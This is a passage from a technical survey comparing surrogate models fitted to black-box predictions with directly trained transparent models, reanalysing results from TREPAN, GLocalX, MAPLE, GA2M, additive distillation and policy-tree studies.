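Mahya and Fürnkranz give no error bars. With 200 German test cases, a fidelity near 0.8 has a standard error of about three points, and JRip's lead of 4.5 points is nine applicants. A fidelity of 0.809 would be 161.8 applicants out of 200, so the figures may be averages over several splits. Adult has almost 49,000 people, so the 1.5-point lead there is unlikely to be due to chance in the test cases, but a different forest might still give a different result. *CFIRE* (2025), which introduces another way of merging local explanations into rules, deals with this problem by testing its method on 50 well-performing black boxes per task.

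### What the Adult figures imply about the black box

Mahya and Fürnkranz do not report the forest's accuracy, but the agreement bounds from the theory section limit it. If all the Adult figures are plain shares of the same test set, the forest's accuracy is between 79.6% and 81.8%. The lower bound comes from JRip's fidelity. GLocalX's best version is right on 76.2% of cases and disagrees with the forest on 5.8%, which gives an upper bound of 82.0%, and the two-rule version lowers this to 81.8%.

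JRip, at 83.9%, is more accurate than the black box it describes. Rudin's rule would forbid using this forest for a high-stakes decision, because a more accurate transparent model exists. The forest is also a poor test case for defenders of black boxes, whose argument depends on black boxes that predict better than transparent models.

If JRip and the forest made their errors independently, they would agree on about 72% of cases. They agree on 95.7%, so they must share most of their errors. If the forest's accuracy is taken as 81.8%, the reported figures determine how the errors overlap in every 1,000 test cases.

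| Cases per 1,000 | JRip | GLocalX (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the forest and the rules are wrong | 150 | 181 |
| Only the forest is wrong | 32 | 1 |
| Only the rules are wrong | 11 | 57 |
| Total disagreements | 43 | 58 |

GLocalX repeats 181 of the forest's 182 mistakes, and JRip repeats 150. If the forest's accuracy is instead at the bottom of the possible range, GLocalX repeats about 94% of the mistakes and JRip about 79%. Someone looking for the black box's mistakes might therefore prefer GLocalX, despite its lower overall fidelity.

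Another possible explanation is that GLocalX predicts the more common class for almost everyone. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicted a low income would be about 76% accurate, and GLocalX's accuracy is 76.2%. In the German data, 70% of applicants are good risks, and GLocalX's accuracy is 70.0%. If the forest's mistakes on Adult are mostly high earners whom it labels as low earners, always predicting a low income would repeat nearly all of those mistakes too.

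Some of GLocalX's rules predict high incomes, so it does not always give the more common answer. But the reported figures can't show how much it learned beyond that answer. Cohen's kappa or a separate fidelity for each class would show this, and either is easy to compute from the predictions.

### MAPLE and GA2M

Mahya and Fürnkranz ran a second comparison using methods that weight features, with GA2M as the directly trained model and MAPLE (model agnostic supervised local explanations) as the surrogate.

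The GA2M algorithm builds a small tree that uses only one feature, then another that uses only the next, and cycles through the features many times. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The trees for each feature add up to that feature's curve. The algorithm then adds terms for pairs of features.

MAPLE starts from an ensemble of $K$ trees and uses it to decide which training cases resemble the case $x$ that needs explaining. The weight of training case $x_i$ is the share of trees that put it in the same leaf as $x$:

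$$w_i(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\text{tree } k \text{ puts } x_i \text{ and } x \text{ in the same leaf}]$$

It then fits a linear regression with these weights. The coefficients explain the prediction for $x$, and another case gets another regression.

To score the two methods in the same way, Mahya and Fürnkranz reduced each to a single weight per feature. They multiplied the weights by a person's feature values, added up the results and chose a cut-off. They measured both accuracy and fidelity by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

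| Dataset | GA2M fidelity | MAPLE fidelity | GA2M accuracy | MAPLE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.901 | 0.734 | 0.851 | 0.723 |
| German | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.652 | 0.609 |
| Heart disease | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.989 | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.947 |
| NHANES I | 0.867 | 0.788 | 0.826 | 0.745 |
| Bank | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.731 | 0.713 |

Mahya and Fürnkranz write that GA2M has higher accuracy and fidelity on every dataset. Their table has two exceptions: MAPLE has higher fidelity on Bank and higher accuracy on credit card fraud.

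The larger problem is that reducing each method to one weight per feature removes what makes it useful. GA2M loses its curves and pair terms, and MAPLE loses its local detail because Mahya and Fürnkranz averaged its regression weights over all cases. A feature that raises predictions for young people and lowers them for old people could end up with an average weight near zero. The experiment therefore compares two crude linear scores, neither of which is an explanation that a user of GA2M or MAPLE would normally see.

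It is also unclear whether MAPLE was acting as a surrogate. It can predict outcomes itself or explain another model, depending on which labels the analyst gives it. The formula in the paper fits the regressions to $y_i$, which is also the paper's symbol for a true label. If Mahya and Fürnkranz trained MAPLE on true labels, this comparison contains no surrogate. For these reasons, the rule experiment is the better evidence.

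### Fitted and assembled surrogates

GLocalX assembles a global explanation from local ones rather than fitting one rule set to all of the black box's predictions. An experiment with additive models suggests that assembling an explanation this way can greatly reduce its fidelity.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on five datasets. They fitted additive models to each network's scores, with curves built from either small trees or smooth splines. For comparison, they made additive explanations in three other ways.

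Partial dependence produces a curve for each feature. For income, it sets everyone's income to one value, such as 40, averages the network's predictions, and repeats this for other values. SHAP divides each prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Tan and colleagues turned each feature's SHAP contributions into a curve by averaging them over cases with the same value of that feature. They did the same with contributions computed from gradients, multiplying each feature's value by the slope of the prediction with respect to that feature.

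The table gives the fidelity error, the square root of the mean squared difference from the network's scores. Lower is better, and the scale differs between columns.

| Explanation | Bikeshare | Loan | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted, tree curves | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Fitted, spline curves | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
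| SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The fitted surrogates match the network best on every dataset. On the loan data, the SHAP curves have nearly three times the error of the fitted ones, but on the FICO credit data the methods hardly differ.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, offer a likely reason for the variation. They prove that summing partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model when the features are independent, but may not when they are dependent. The features in a loan file are rarely independent, since income, debt and credit history tend to be correlated.

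Averaging SHAP contributions into curves can add a lot of error. For any single case, the contributions add up to the network's prediction. Used case by case on the loan data, they predicted the true outcomes with an error of 1.99, close to the network's 1.91, but after they were averaged into curves, the error was 5.10. Gradient explanations can be even less accurate. On the Magic data, Tan and colleagues also explained a smaller network, and the gradient explanation had a fidelity error of 35.4, compared with about 1.1 for the fitted surrogates. They traced this to 16 extreme gradients that distorted the averages.

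GLocalX merges rules instead of averaging curves, and it checks each merge against data, so these results do not apply exactly. But they show that a surrogate can lose most of its fidelity in the assembly step. JRip's lead over GLocalX is therefore weak evidence about surrogates fitted to the black box's predictions in one step.

### Where a directly trained additive model would fall

Neither the main comparison nor the appendices of the 2018 paper include an additive model trained on the true outcomes of these five datasets. For the two regression datasets, the projection identity can partly fill the gap. It implies that a directly trained model's squared fidelity error exceeds the surrogate's by no more than the network's own squared error. The network's error on the loan data is 1.91, so the directly trained model's fidelity error can be at most

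$$\sqrt{1.74^2 + 1.91^2} \approx 2.6$$

| Fidelity error | Loan | Bikeshare |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted surrogate (tree curves) | 1.74 | 0.92 |
| Directly trained model, calculated range | 1.7 to 2.6 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Partial dependence | 3.85 | 0.94 |
| SHAP | 4.83 | 0.96 |
| Gradients | 5.93 | 1.20 |

On the loan data, a directly trained additive model would therefore describe the network better than any of the assembled explanations, without querying the network. A researcher who compared it only with the SHAP curves would conclude, like Mahya and Fürnkranz, that direct training gives the better explanation. Compared with the fitted surrogate, however, the directly trained model would tie or lose. The calculation ignores sampling error, which should be small with more than 42,000 loans and 22 features. On Bikeshare, the range is too wide to rank the directly trained model against SHAP or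 partial dependence.

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2023), a revised version of the same work, Tan, Hooker and colleagues did train an additive model directly, but on artificial data. They generated 50,000 cases from a formula that adds up the separate effects of eight features, and included two more features that have no effect. They trained a large network and a small one with eight hidden units to predict the result. Then they fitted the same kind of additive model to the true values and to each network's predictions, changing only the labels.

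They scored all the models against the truth, not against the networks. Since the directly trained model is almost perfect, its distance from each network must be within 0.02 of that network's own error. The surrogates' distances from the networks appear in the 2018 appendix.

| Error | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Network against the truth | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Surrogate against the truth | 0.12 | 0.46 |
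| Directly trained model against the truth | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Surrogate against the network | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Directly trained model against the network, calculated | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.44 to 0.48 |

Here the surrogate clearly has the higher fidelity, and by much more for the small network. The small network makes large mistakes that additive curves can represent, which is when the theory gives a surrogate its greatest advantage. The sizes fit as well. From the networks' errors and the surrogates' distances from them, the identity predicts that the surrogates should miss the truth by about 0.12 and 0.44. The reported errors are 0.12 and 0.46. (The two versions of the paper report slightly different errors for the small network, so an exact match is not to be expected.)

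R squared would hide much of this difference. The formula's variance is about 5.7, so for the large network both additive models would score above 0.99. For the small network, the surrogate would score above 0.99 and the directly trained model about 0.96, even though the directly trained model's mean squared error against that network is about ten times the surrogate's.

Two other experiments in the 2018 paper tested whether the surrogate's curves reveal something specific to the network. In one, Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia data after grouping continuous measurements, such as respiration rate, into a few medical categories. They then fitted the surrogate using the original ungrouped measurements, and its curves still showed steps at the category boundaries. There is no particular reason to expect those steps in a model trained directly on the ungrouped data and outcomes,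 because they come from the grouping of the network's inputs.

They also used the curves to predict where the networks would be wrong. On the artificial data, the large network's error was 0.17 in cases where its surrogate departed from the known formula, compared with 0.14 overall. The small network's error was 0.42 in cases where its surrogate followed the formula closely, compared with 0.48 overall. These differences are modest but in the expected direction. This test wouldn't have worked with a directly trained model, because its curves don't reflect either network's mistakes.

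### Changing only the labels

A controlled comparison on real data would follow the same plan as the artificial experiment, with the missing fidelity scores added. The analyst would use one part of the data to train the black box, another to train two readable models and a third for testing. Both readable models would use the same algorithm, size limit and training cases, but one would learn from the true outcomes and the other from the black box's predictions. The analyst would score both models against the black box's predictions and the true outcomes, then repeat the experiment with new splits and several black boxes. Any consistent difference in fidelity would have to come from the labels used in training.

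The experiment could then add other differences one at a time. Letting the readable models train on the same cases as the black box would show how much shared data raises agreement. Giving the surrogate additional, invented cases would show how much querying the black box helps. Fidelity can also depend on the choice of test cases. When Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network trained on the middle 80% of incomes in a housing dataset, the surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in that range but only 0.29 for the lowest tenth.

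The algorithm should preferably not be greedy, since greedy search can reverse the expected order of the two models. Vidal and Ferry point out that solvers for optimal trees and rule lists would work just as well with a black box's outputs in place of the true labels. If an optimal surrogate still had lower fidelity on new cases than a directly trained model of the same size, the cause would have to be overfitting or chance.

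No published study appears to have run the whole design on real data. Studies often compare surrogates only with each other, as Herbinger and colleagues did with four kinds of tree.

Eshbaugh came close to a direct comparison in an experiment on medical insurance costs. A linear regression trained on the true costs had an R squared of 0.78 against those costs. A linear surrogate for a neural network had an R squared of 0.67 against the true costs and 0.92 against the network. Eshbaugh does not report how well the first regression matched the network, but the projection identity suggests an R squared of about 0.8.

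That estimate is shaky. The network scored 0.87, so its errors amount to 13% of the variance in costs. For the identity to hold, 11 of those 13 points would have to be linear error, which a network should easily learn to correct. Some of the gap between the two regressions probably comes from chance or from differences in how Eshbaugh fitted them.

Selbæk and Hammer include most of the clean design. They use 13 real datasets, four kinds of black box and 20 random splits, and they treat each dataset as one observation because repeated splits of the same data are not independent evidence. They build explanations for two targets, the true outcome and the black box's prediction, and one of their baselines is a spline additive model fitted directly to the target. However, they score each model against the target it was built for, and the comparison here also requires scoring the outcome-trained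 splines against the black box.

They argue that explaining a complex model additively loses the same information as fitting an additive model to the data, namely the interactions between features. This is correct about interactions, but the two approaches can differ in other ways. In the artificial experiment, the small network's additive surrogate and the directly trained model both left out interactions, but only the surrogate reproduced the network's large additive mistakes.

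## Experiments in which the surrogate can query the black box

An analyst can train a surrogate on as many invented cases as they choose to run through the black box. In the loan example, the surrogate could learn from six million invented applicants, while the directly trained tree had six.

The extra cases matter most near the bottom of a decision tree, because each split divides the remaining data. If a tree starts with 300 patients and each split halves the group, only about 19 are left for choosing the fifth split. GLocalX gets some extra cases from LORE's artificial neighbours, but other methods rely on queries much more heavily.

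### How TREPAN builds a tree

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik designed TREPAN around queries to the black box. The black boxes in their experiments were neural networks, but TREPAN needs only a model that can label cases. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), describes a slightly improved version and reports tests on more problems.

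TREPAN first replaces the true outcomes of the training cases with the network's predictions. It also estimates how often each value of each feature occurs. It counts the values of categorical features, and for numerical features it places a small bell curve over every recorded value and averages the curves.

TREPAN then generates artificial cases at any node that too few real ones reach. Suppose the analyst has set a minimum of 1,000 cases, and 30 real applicants reach a node for people with incomes below 40 and debts above 10. TREPAN generates another 970, drawing each feature separately from its estimated distribution while keeping income and debt within the node's ranges. The network labels them, and TREPAN uses all 1,000 to choose the next question. Craven and Shavlik also used a minimum of 1,000, and Craven later raised it to 10,000.

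Most tree algorithms finish one branch before starting another. TREPAN instead expands whichever node $n$ offers the largest possible gain in fidelity:

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

Reach is the share of all cases that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that receives 60% of cases and matches the network on 95% of them scores 0.03. One that receives 20% and matches on 70% scores 0.06, so TREPAN splits it first.

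TREPAN's trees can also use m-of-n splits, which test whether at least m out of n conditions hold, such as two or more of "income below 40", "debt above 10" and "has defaulted before". An ordinary tree needs several splits to express this. TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, either leaving m unchanged or raising it by one, and accepts a change if it separates the network's labels better. It doesn't let a feature appear in two m-of-n splits on the same path, because creating a case that satisfies all the conditions could then become very hard.

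A node becomes a leaf when its cases almost certainly all have the same label. Craven and Shavlik required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases at the node shared a label. By the formula in Craven's thesis, about 52 cases are enough to meet this requirement if the network gives them all the same label. The analyst also sets a maximum tree size, which was 15 splits in the 1995 experiments and 31 in the thesis.

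### TREPAN against directly trained trees

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, two algorithms that learned from the true outcomes. C4.5 was a standard method for building decision trees, and ID2-of-3 is similar but uses m-of-n splits. The last two rows of the table are not from their paper. They are calculated from the limit in the theory section, which is that two models' agreement cannot exceed 100% minus the difference between their accuracies.

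| Percent | Heart disease | Promoters (DNA) | Protein coding (DNA) | Voting records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, accuracy | 84.5 | 90.6 | 94.1 | 92.2 |
| C4.5, accuracy | 71.0 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 89.2 |
| ID2-of-3, accuracy | 74.6 | 83.5 | 90.9 | 87.8 |
| TREPAN, accuracy | 81.8 | 87.6 | 91.4 | 90.8 |
| TREPAN, fidelity | 94.1 | 85.7 | 92.4 | 95.9 |
| C4.5, highest possible fidelity | 86.5 | 93.8 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
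| ID2-of-3, highest possible fidelity | 90.1 | 92.9 | 96.8 | 95.6 |

TREPAN's trees predict the true outcomes better than the directly trained trees on all four problems, although TREPAN never uses those outcomes. The differences are statistically significant on every problem except promoters. The theory predicts this advantage when records are scarce and the black box has smoothed away some of their noise. The heart data, for example, cover only 303 patients.

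Craven and Shavlik did not report how often the C4.5 and ID2-of-3 trees agreed with the network, and Craven's thesis gives fidelity only for TREPAN. The calculated limits on fidelity show that on heart disease, neither directly trained tree could have matched the network as closely as TREPAN did. On voting records, TREPAN must have had slightly higher fidelity than ID2-of-3, but C4.5's might have been higher still. The limits do not show which method had the highest fidelity on the other two problems. On promoters, for example, TREPAN's fidelity is 85.7%, and C4.5's could be anywhere between 75.0% and 93.8%.

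The thesis improves both TREPAN and ID2-of-3 and adds two more problems, but heart disease is still the only problem for which the limits show whether TREPAN is more faithful than the directly trained trees. TREPAN's fidelity on heart disease is 96.0%, while the directly trained trees could have reached at most 90.1% and 91.7%.

Craven chose problems on which networks were more accurate than directly trained trees, because extracting rules makes most sense there. This choice also favours the surrogate, since a large gap in accuracy limits how often a directly trained tree can agree with the network. In Mahya and Fürnkranz's experiment on Adult, the directly trained rules were more accurate than the black box and far more accurate than the surrogate. The choice of problems could therefore explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

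TREPAN's trees also have fewer splits. On protein coding, they averaged 10, compared with 155 for C4.5 and 66 for ID2-of-3. But an m-of-n split takes longer to read than a split on a single condition. On promoters, TREPAN's trees averaged 23.8 conditions in total, compared with 11.2 for C4.5's.

To measure how much the queries themselves contributed, Craven ran TREPAN without them, so that it learned only from the network's labels for the training cases. Fidelity was clearly worse on three problems (heart disease, promoters and the pronunciation of English words) and about the same on protein coding and voting. Queries probably added little on protein coding because each tree already had 15,000 training cases. On the sixth problem, diagnosing faults in telephone lines, removing the queries raised fidelity from 89.3% to more than 95%.

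### Sampling from a Gaussian mixture

Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, it can miss relationships between them, such as a tendency for people with high incomes to have low debts. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) fitted a Gaussian mixture to the inputs, which can capture some of these relationships by describing the data as several overlapping clusters. Features are independent within a cluster, but one cluster can have high incomes and low debts while another has low incomes and high debts.

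Their algorithm grows a tree greedily, drawing a fresh sample of cases at each node. Suppose the path to a node requires each feature $i$ to lie between $s_i$ and $t_i$. The algorithm picks cluster $j$ with probability proportional to

$$w_j \times q_{j1} \times q_{j2} \times \cdots \times q_{jd}$$

where $w_j$ is the cluster's share of the population, $d$ is the number of features, and $q_{ji}$ is the chance that feature $i$ lies within its limits for a member of cluster $j$. Each $q_{ji}$ is the area under the cluster's bell curve for that feature between the two limits. Multiplied together, the $q$ terms give the chance that a member of the cluster would reach the node. If one cluster holds 80% of people and 1% of them would reach the node, while another holds 20% and 36% would reach it, the second supplies nine in ten of the sampled cases. The algorithm then draws each feature from the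 chosen cluster's bell curve, cut off at the limits.

Every case drawn in this way reaches the node. Born-again trees, an earlier method by Breiman and Shang (1996), also learn from artificial cases labelled by the black box, but they generate cases for the whole population and discard those that don't reach the node (rejection sampling). If one case in 500 reaches a node, getting 1,000 usable cases takes about 500,000 attempts, so deep nodes run short of data.

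To measure the effect on stability, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same black box, a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, and counted how often two trees had the same feature and threshold at the same position. With 2,000 samples per node, the average proportion of matches was 0.52 for their algorithm and 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 0.67 and 0.25. Even at 0.67, a third of the tree's questions change when an analyst repeats the extraction.

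They also proved that the instability disappears with enough samples, because the extracted tree then agrees as closely as desired with the tree that greedy search would build from unlimited data. The proof assumes that each node has a single best split and that the distribution of inputs is smooth and bounded. It covers only sampling error, so greedy search can still produce a poor tree, as the three-feature example in the theory section showed. The guarantee also applies only to cases drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real cases.

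### What the CART baseline learned from

Bastani and colleagues compared their algorithm with CART, a standard method for building decision trees, on 12 tasks. They scored the classification tasks with F1, which combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that match the black box.

| Task | Black box | Measure of fidelity | With queries | CART |
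|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Forest | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Breast cancer | Network | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | Forest | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Dermatology | Network | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Prostate cancer | Forest | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
| Prostate cancer | Network | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | Forest | Squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Car fuel economy | Network | Squared error | 2.37 | 2.59 |
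| Student grades | Forest | Squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Student grades | Network | Squared error | 4.27 | 5.10 |
| Mountain car | Control policy | Agreement | 81.3% | 78.6% |
| Pendulum | Control policy | Squared error | 0.56 | 1.66 |

The algorithm with queries wins all 12 comparisons. The CART baseline almost certainly learned from the black box's predictions for the training cases rather than from the true outcomes, so these wins are not strong evidence that surrogates describe black boxes better than directly trained models do. The paper does not specify which labels CART used, but *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), a shorter paper by the same researchers, says that CART learned from those predictions. The two papers also give identical fidelity figures for breast cancer and student grades with a forest.

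CART is therefore a surrogate here too, and the table contains no directly trained models. The table shows how much invented cases help an analyst who already has the black box's labels for the real ones. The gain is consistent but often small, between 0.003 and 0.082 in F1. It is largest on prostate cancer, where extra data can help most because there are only 97 patients, but it is much smaller there when the black box is a network.

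### A language model as the analyst

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) let GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, choose the queries. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or disability, then made 24 copies, each with a deliberate flaw. GPT-6 Astra could send data for invented patients to a model and see only its predictions. It then had to write a surrogate as a sum of simple terms.

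The language model's surrogates had an average R squared of 0.976 against the models they described. Surrogates that an analyst fitted to the models' predictions for the real training patients averaged 0.959. But the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, so their closer fit may come from their size as much as from better queries. Liu and Yang acknowledge that a clinician could not read the longer surrogates at a glance.

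The planted flaws are a better test of what querying can reveal. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. Nothing in the patients' records reflects these flaws, so a model trained directly on outcomes would have missed them all. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and all three failures were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script written to look for these three kinds of flaw also used queries and found all 24 flaws. Invented patients were not essential to finding the flaws, since the flaws also changed predictions for real patients.

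The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 15% described something that they did not find in the model. However, checking a report takes only another query and needs no patient outcomes.

### Queries outside the real data

Training does little to constrain a black box's predictions on cases unlike its training data. An algorithm that samples age and years of employment separately may generate a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The black box will still return a prediction for this applicant, but it will be arbitrary. A surrogate limited to a few splits may then use some of them to describe applicants who cannot exist.

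Craven thought this was why queries lowered fidelity on the telephone data, where many features depend on one another. Another of Craven's tests supports this explanation. When TREPAN drew cases with every value equally likely, fidelity fell on three of the six problems, most of all on the telephone data. Re-estimating the distributions at individual nodes, which should capture some of the dependencies, made almost no difference on any problem.

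Lu and Lee (2025) still use uniform sampling in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, partly because it simplifies their proof that splits become stable as the number of artificial cases grows. At each important node, their method draws a new sample and finds the best split, typically repeating this 100 times, and keeps the most common split.

Lu and Lee's main example uses Boston house prices. A tree fitted to a random forest in this way predicted the true prices with a mean squared error of 14.9, compared with 24.9 for a directly trained tree and 10.9 for the forest. The surrogate has a few carefully chosen splits at the top and large, unreadable subtrees below them, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate the readable part is. They did not report how closely the directly trained tree matched the forest.

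Uniform sampling can also produce branches that cover few or no real houses. One branch in the readable part implies that a house with seven or more rooms in a poorer area costs less than a smaller house in a richer one, but only 1.2% of the recorded houses, about six of the 506, fall into that branch. In a tree for a different black box, two branches contained no recorded houses. Lu and Lee sensibly recommend printing the share of real data beside every node, and a reader should probably ignore a branch that has almost none.

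A simpler precaution is to query the black box on real cases whose outcomes are unknown. A lender has many of these, including every applicant it rejected. Such cases have realistic combinations of features, and a model trained directly on outcomes cannot use them. Craven suggested this for fields such as genetics, where unlabelled data are plentiful.

An analyst with access to a model's internals can sometimes avoid sampling. Vidal and Ferry describe a method from 2020 that converts a random forest or boosted ensemble into the smallest single tree that gives the same prediction for every possible input. This tree has perfect fidelity, but it may still be too large to read.

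### Surrogates for learned agents

A learned agent chooses a series of actions, such as pushing a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each situation, or state. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns this policy by trial and error, using a reward such as a point for every moment the pole stays up.

In reinforcement learning, the correct action in each state is not recorded, so a transparent policy trained directly has to learn from the reward. This is difficult for decision trees because small adjustments to a tree do not change its actions smoothly. A surrogate is easier to build because the analyst can query the black box for its action in any state and fit an ordinary tree to those actions.

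A surrogate tree can agree with a black-box controller on most states and still perform the task poorly. In the shorter paper by Bastani and colleagues, a black-box controller for the cart and pole earned a reward of 200. A tree built with queries agreed with it on 86.8% of test states and earned 190.0, while CART's tree agreed on 83.8% and earned 35.6. A few wrong actions can tip the pole into positions that the black box never reaches, and a tree trained only on the states the black box visits has no examples of how to recover.

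DAgger, an imitation learning algorithm, deals with this problem by collecting states from both policies. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses DAgger to extract trees from agents. The analyst runs the current tree, queries the black box for the action it would take in each state the tree reached, adds the answers to the training data and fits a new tree. VIPER, a version for decision trees, also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters most according to the black box's estimates of future reward. According to *SPOT* (2025), this produces smaller and more accurate trees than simple imitation.

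Bewley points out that these methods change what fidelity means. An analyst could measure agreement in the states that the black box visits, in those that the tree visits, or only in critical states, and get a different result each time. Training the tree on the states it visits helps it perform well. But if the black box never visits those states, its outputs there may be as arbitrary as its predictions for impossible applicants, and a tree fitted to them may misrepresent the black box's normal behavior.

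Where a surrogate and its black box disagree also matters. Craven used TREPAN on a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building. The resulting tree had only four splits and chose the same action as the network in 89% to 92% of states, including under traffic patterns that were not in its training data. Most of the disagreements came in states where the network rated stopping and continuing about equally, so they are fairly harmless for someone trying to understand the controller.

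Harder tasks seem to need much larger trees. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves scored about as well as their black boxes in most environments, but far worse on two simulated walking and running tasks. On a lunar landing task, the tree did much better than the black box, so someone studying the tree would miss some of the black box's failures. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) extracted trees with about 1,800 splits per agent. A tree that size is too large for a person to follow, though software may be able to verify its properties.

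Learning a readable policy directly from reward has become more practical. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, train a weighted mixture of short programs and add a penalty that gradually forces the mixture to settle on one of them. For a version of the cart-and-pole task, they obtained a single rule, which pushes left whenever

$$-0.16 - 0.31\,p - 2.1\,v - 6.6\,\theta - 2.3\,\omega > 0$$

and right otherwise, where $p$ and $v$ are the cart's position and velocity, and $\theta$ and $\omega$ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. The rule earns the maximum score of 500, so this task does not need a black box.

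However, such a policy can match an existing black box's reward and still explain it poorly, because two agents can earn the same reward in completely different ways. For example, in a maze with two equally short routes, two perfect policies may take different turns at the first junction. Directly trained classifiers do not have this weakness, because two highly accurate classifiers must agree on most inputs.

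Bastani and colleagues extracted a small tree from a black-box controller, which showed that the controller treated left and right differently. They traced this to training runs in which the cart initially moved left, so the controller had explored the opposite situation relatively little. The rule from Hu and colleagues is almost perfectly symmetrical. Someone who used it to explain that controller would learn how to balance a pole, but not that the controller might fail when the cart starts out moving right.

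## Benchmarks of predictive accuracy

A surrogate can also replace its black box. TREPAN's trees predicted the true outcomes better than directly trained trees did, so someone who only wants a readable, accurate model might train a black box, copy it with a surrogate and then discard the black box. The usual reason for expecting this to work is that a properly trained black box smooths out irregularities in the records (Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl, 2022, *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*).

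Accuracy also matters for explanation because it limits fidelity. Few accuracy benchmarks report fidelity, so the limits from the theory section are often the only way to infer anything about it from their results.

### Ninety datasets

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2022) compared the two approaches on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, some real and some simulated. Their black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which separate the two classes with a curved boundary. Their transparent models were decision trees, logistic regressions and RIPPER's rule sets, each limited to seven nodes, coefficients or rules. They took this limit from a psychological theory about how much people can hold in short-term memory.

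To build the surrogates, they replaced the training labels with the best black box's predictions. They then fitted the same three kinds of model, along with TREPAN and RuleFit. RuleFit finds useful rules and adds them to a linear model as extra features. They scored every model by F1 on the held-out quarter of each dataset.

The best black box beat the best directly trained model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). Its lead was small on most of them and very large on a few.

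| Datasets | Number | Surrogates compared with directly trained models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 | Slightly better | 0.003 |
| Black box ahead | 62 | Better | 0.00008 |
| Directly trained model level or ahead | 28 | No significant difference | 0.20 |

The pattern makes sense because copying a black box that predicts no better than a small tree is unlikely to improve the tree. Goethals and colleagues advise analysts to start with a directly trained model, try a black box if the application allows one, and build a surrogate only if the black box is clearly more accurate.

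They also found that the black box's lead in accuracy tended to be larger when a straight boundary separated the classes poorly, and smaller when much of the data was irrelevant to the outcome. They suggest the lead shrinks because black boxes pick up more of the irrelevant data.

### Five algorithms against three

The surrogates had an unfair advantage in this benchmark because Goethals and colleagues used test-set scores to pick the best surrogate from five algorithms and the best directly trained model from only three.

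If all the algorithms are equally accurate and chance affects each test score independently, the best of three will score on average about 0.85 standard deviations above its true accuracy, and the best of five about 1.16. With 100 test cases and a true accuracy of 85%, one standard deviation is 3.6 percentage points, so the surrogates would appear 1.1 points better even with no real advantage. The actual bias is probably smaller, because the scores of models tested on the same cases are correlated, but the reported benefit is also small.

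The two additional algorithms may also be better than the other three on some datasets. RuleFit can be trained just as well on true outcomes as on a black box's predictions, so higher accuracy for RuleFit doesn't show that the black box's labels helped.

The split into 62 and 28 datasets has a similar problem because it depends on the same test scores. Some datasets are in the larger group partly because the directly trained models did poorly on the test cases by chance, which tends to make surrogates look better by comparison. In the smaller group, the directly trained models are more likely to have done well by chance. Some of the contrast between the groups would therefore appear even if surrogates had the same advantage on all datasets. A test on 28 datasets can also easily miss a small difference.

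The most important omission for explanation is that Goethals and colleagues did not calculate how closely the directly trained models matched the black boxes, though they had all the predictions needed to do so.

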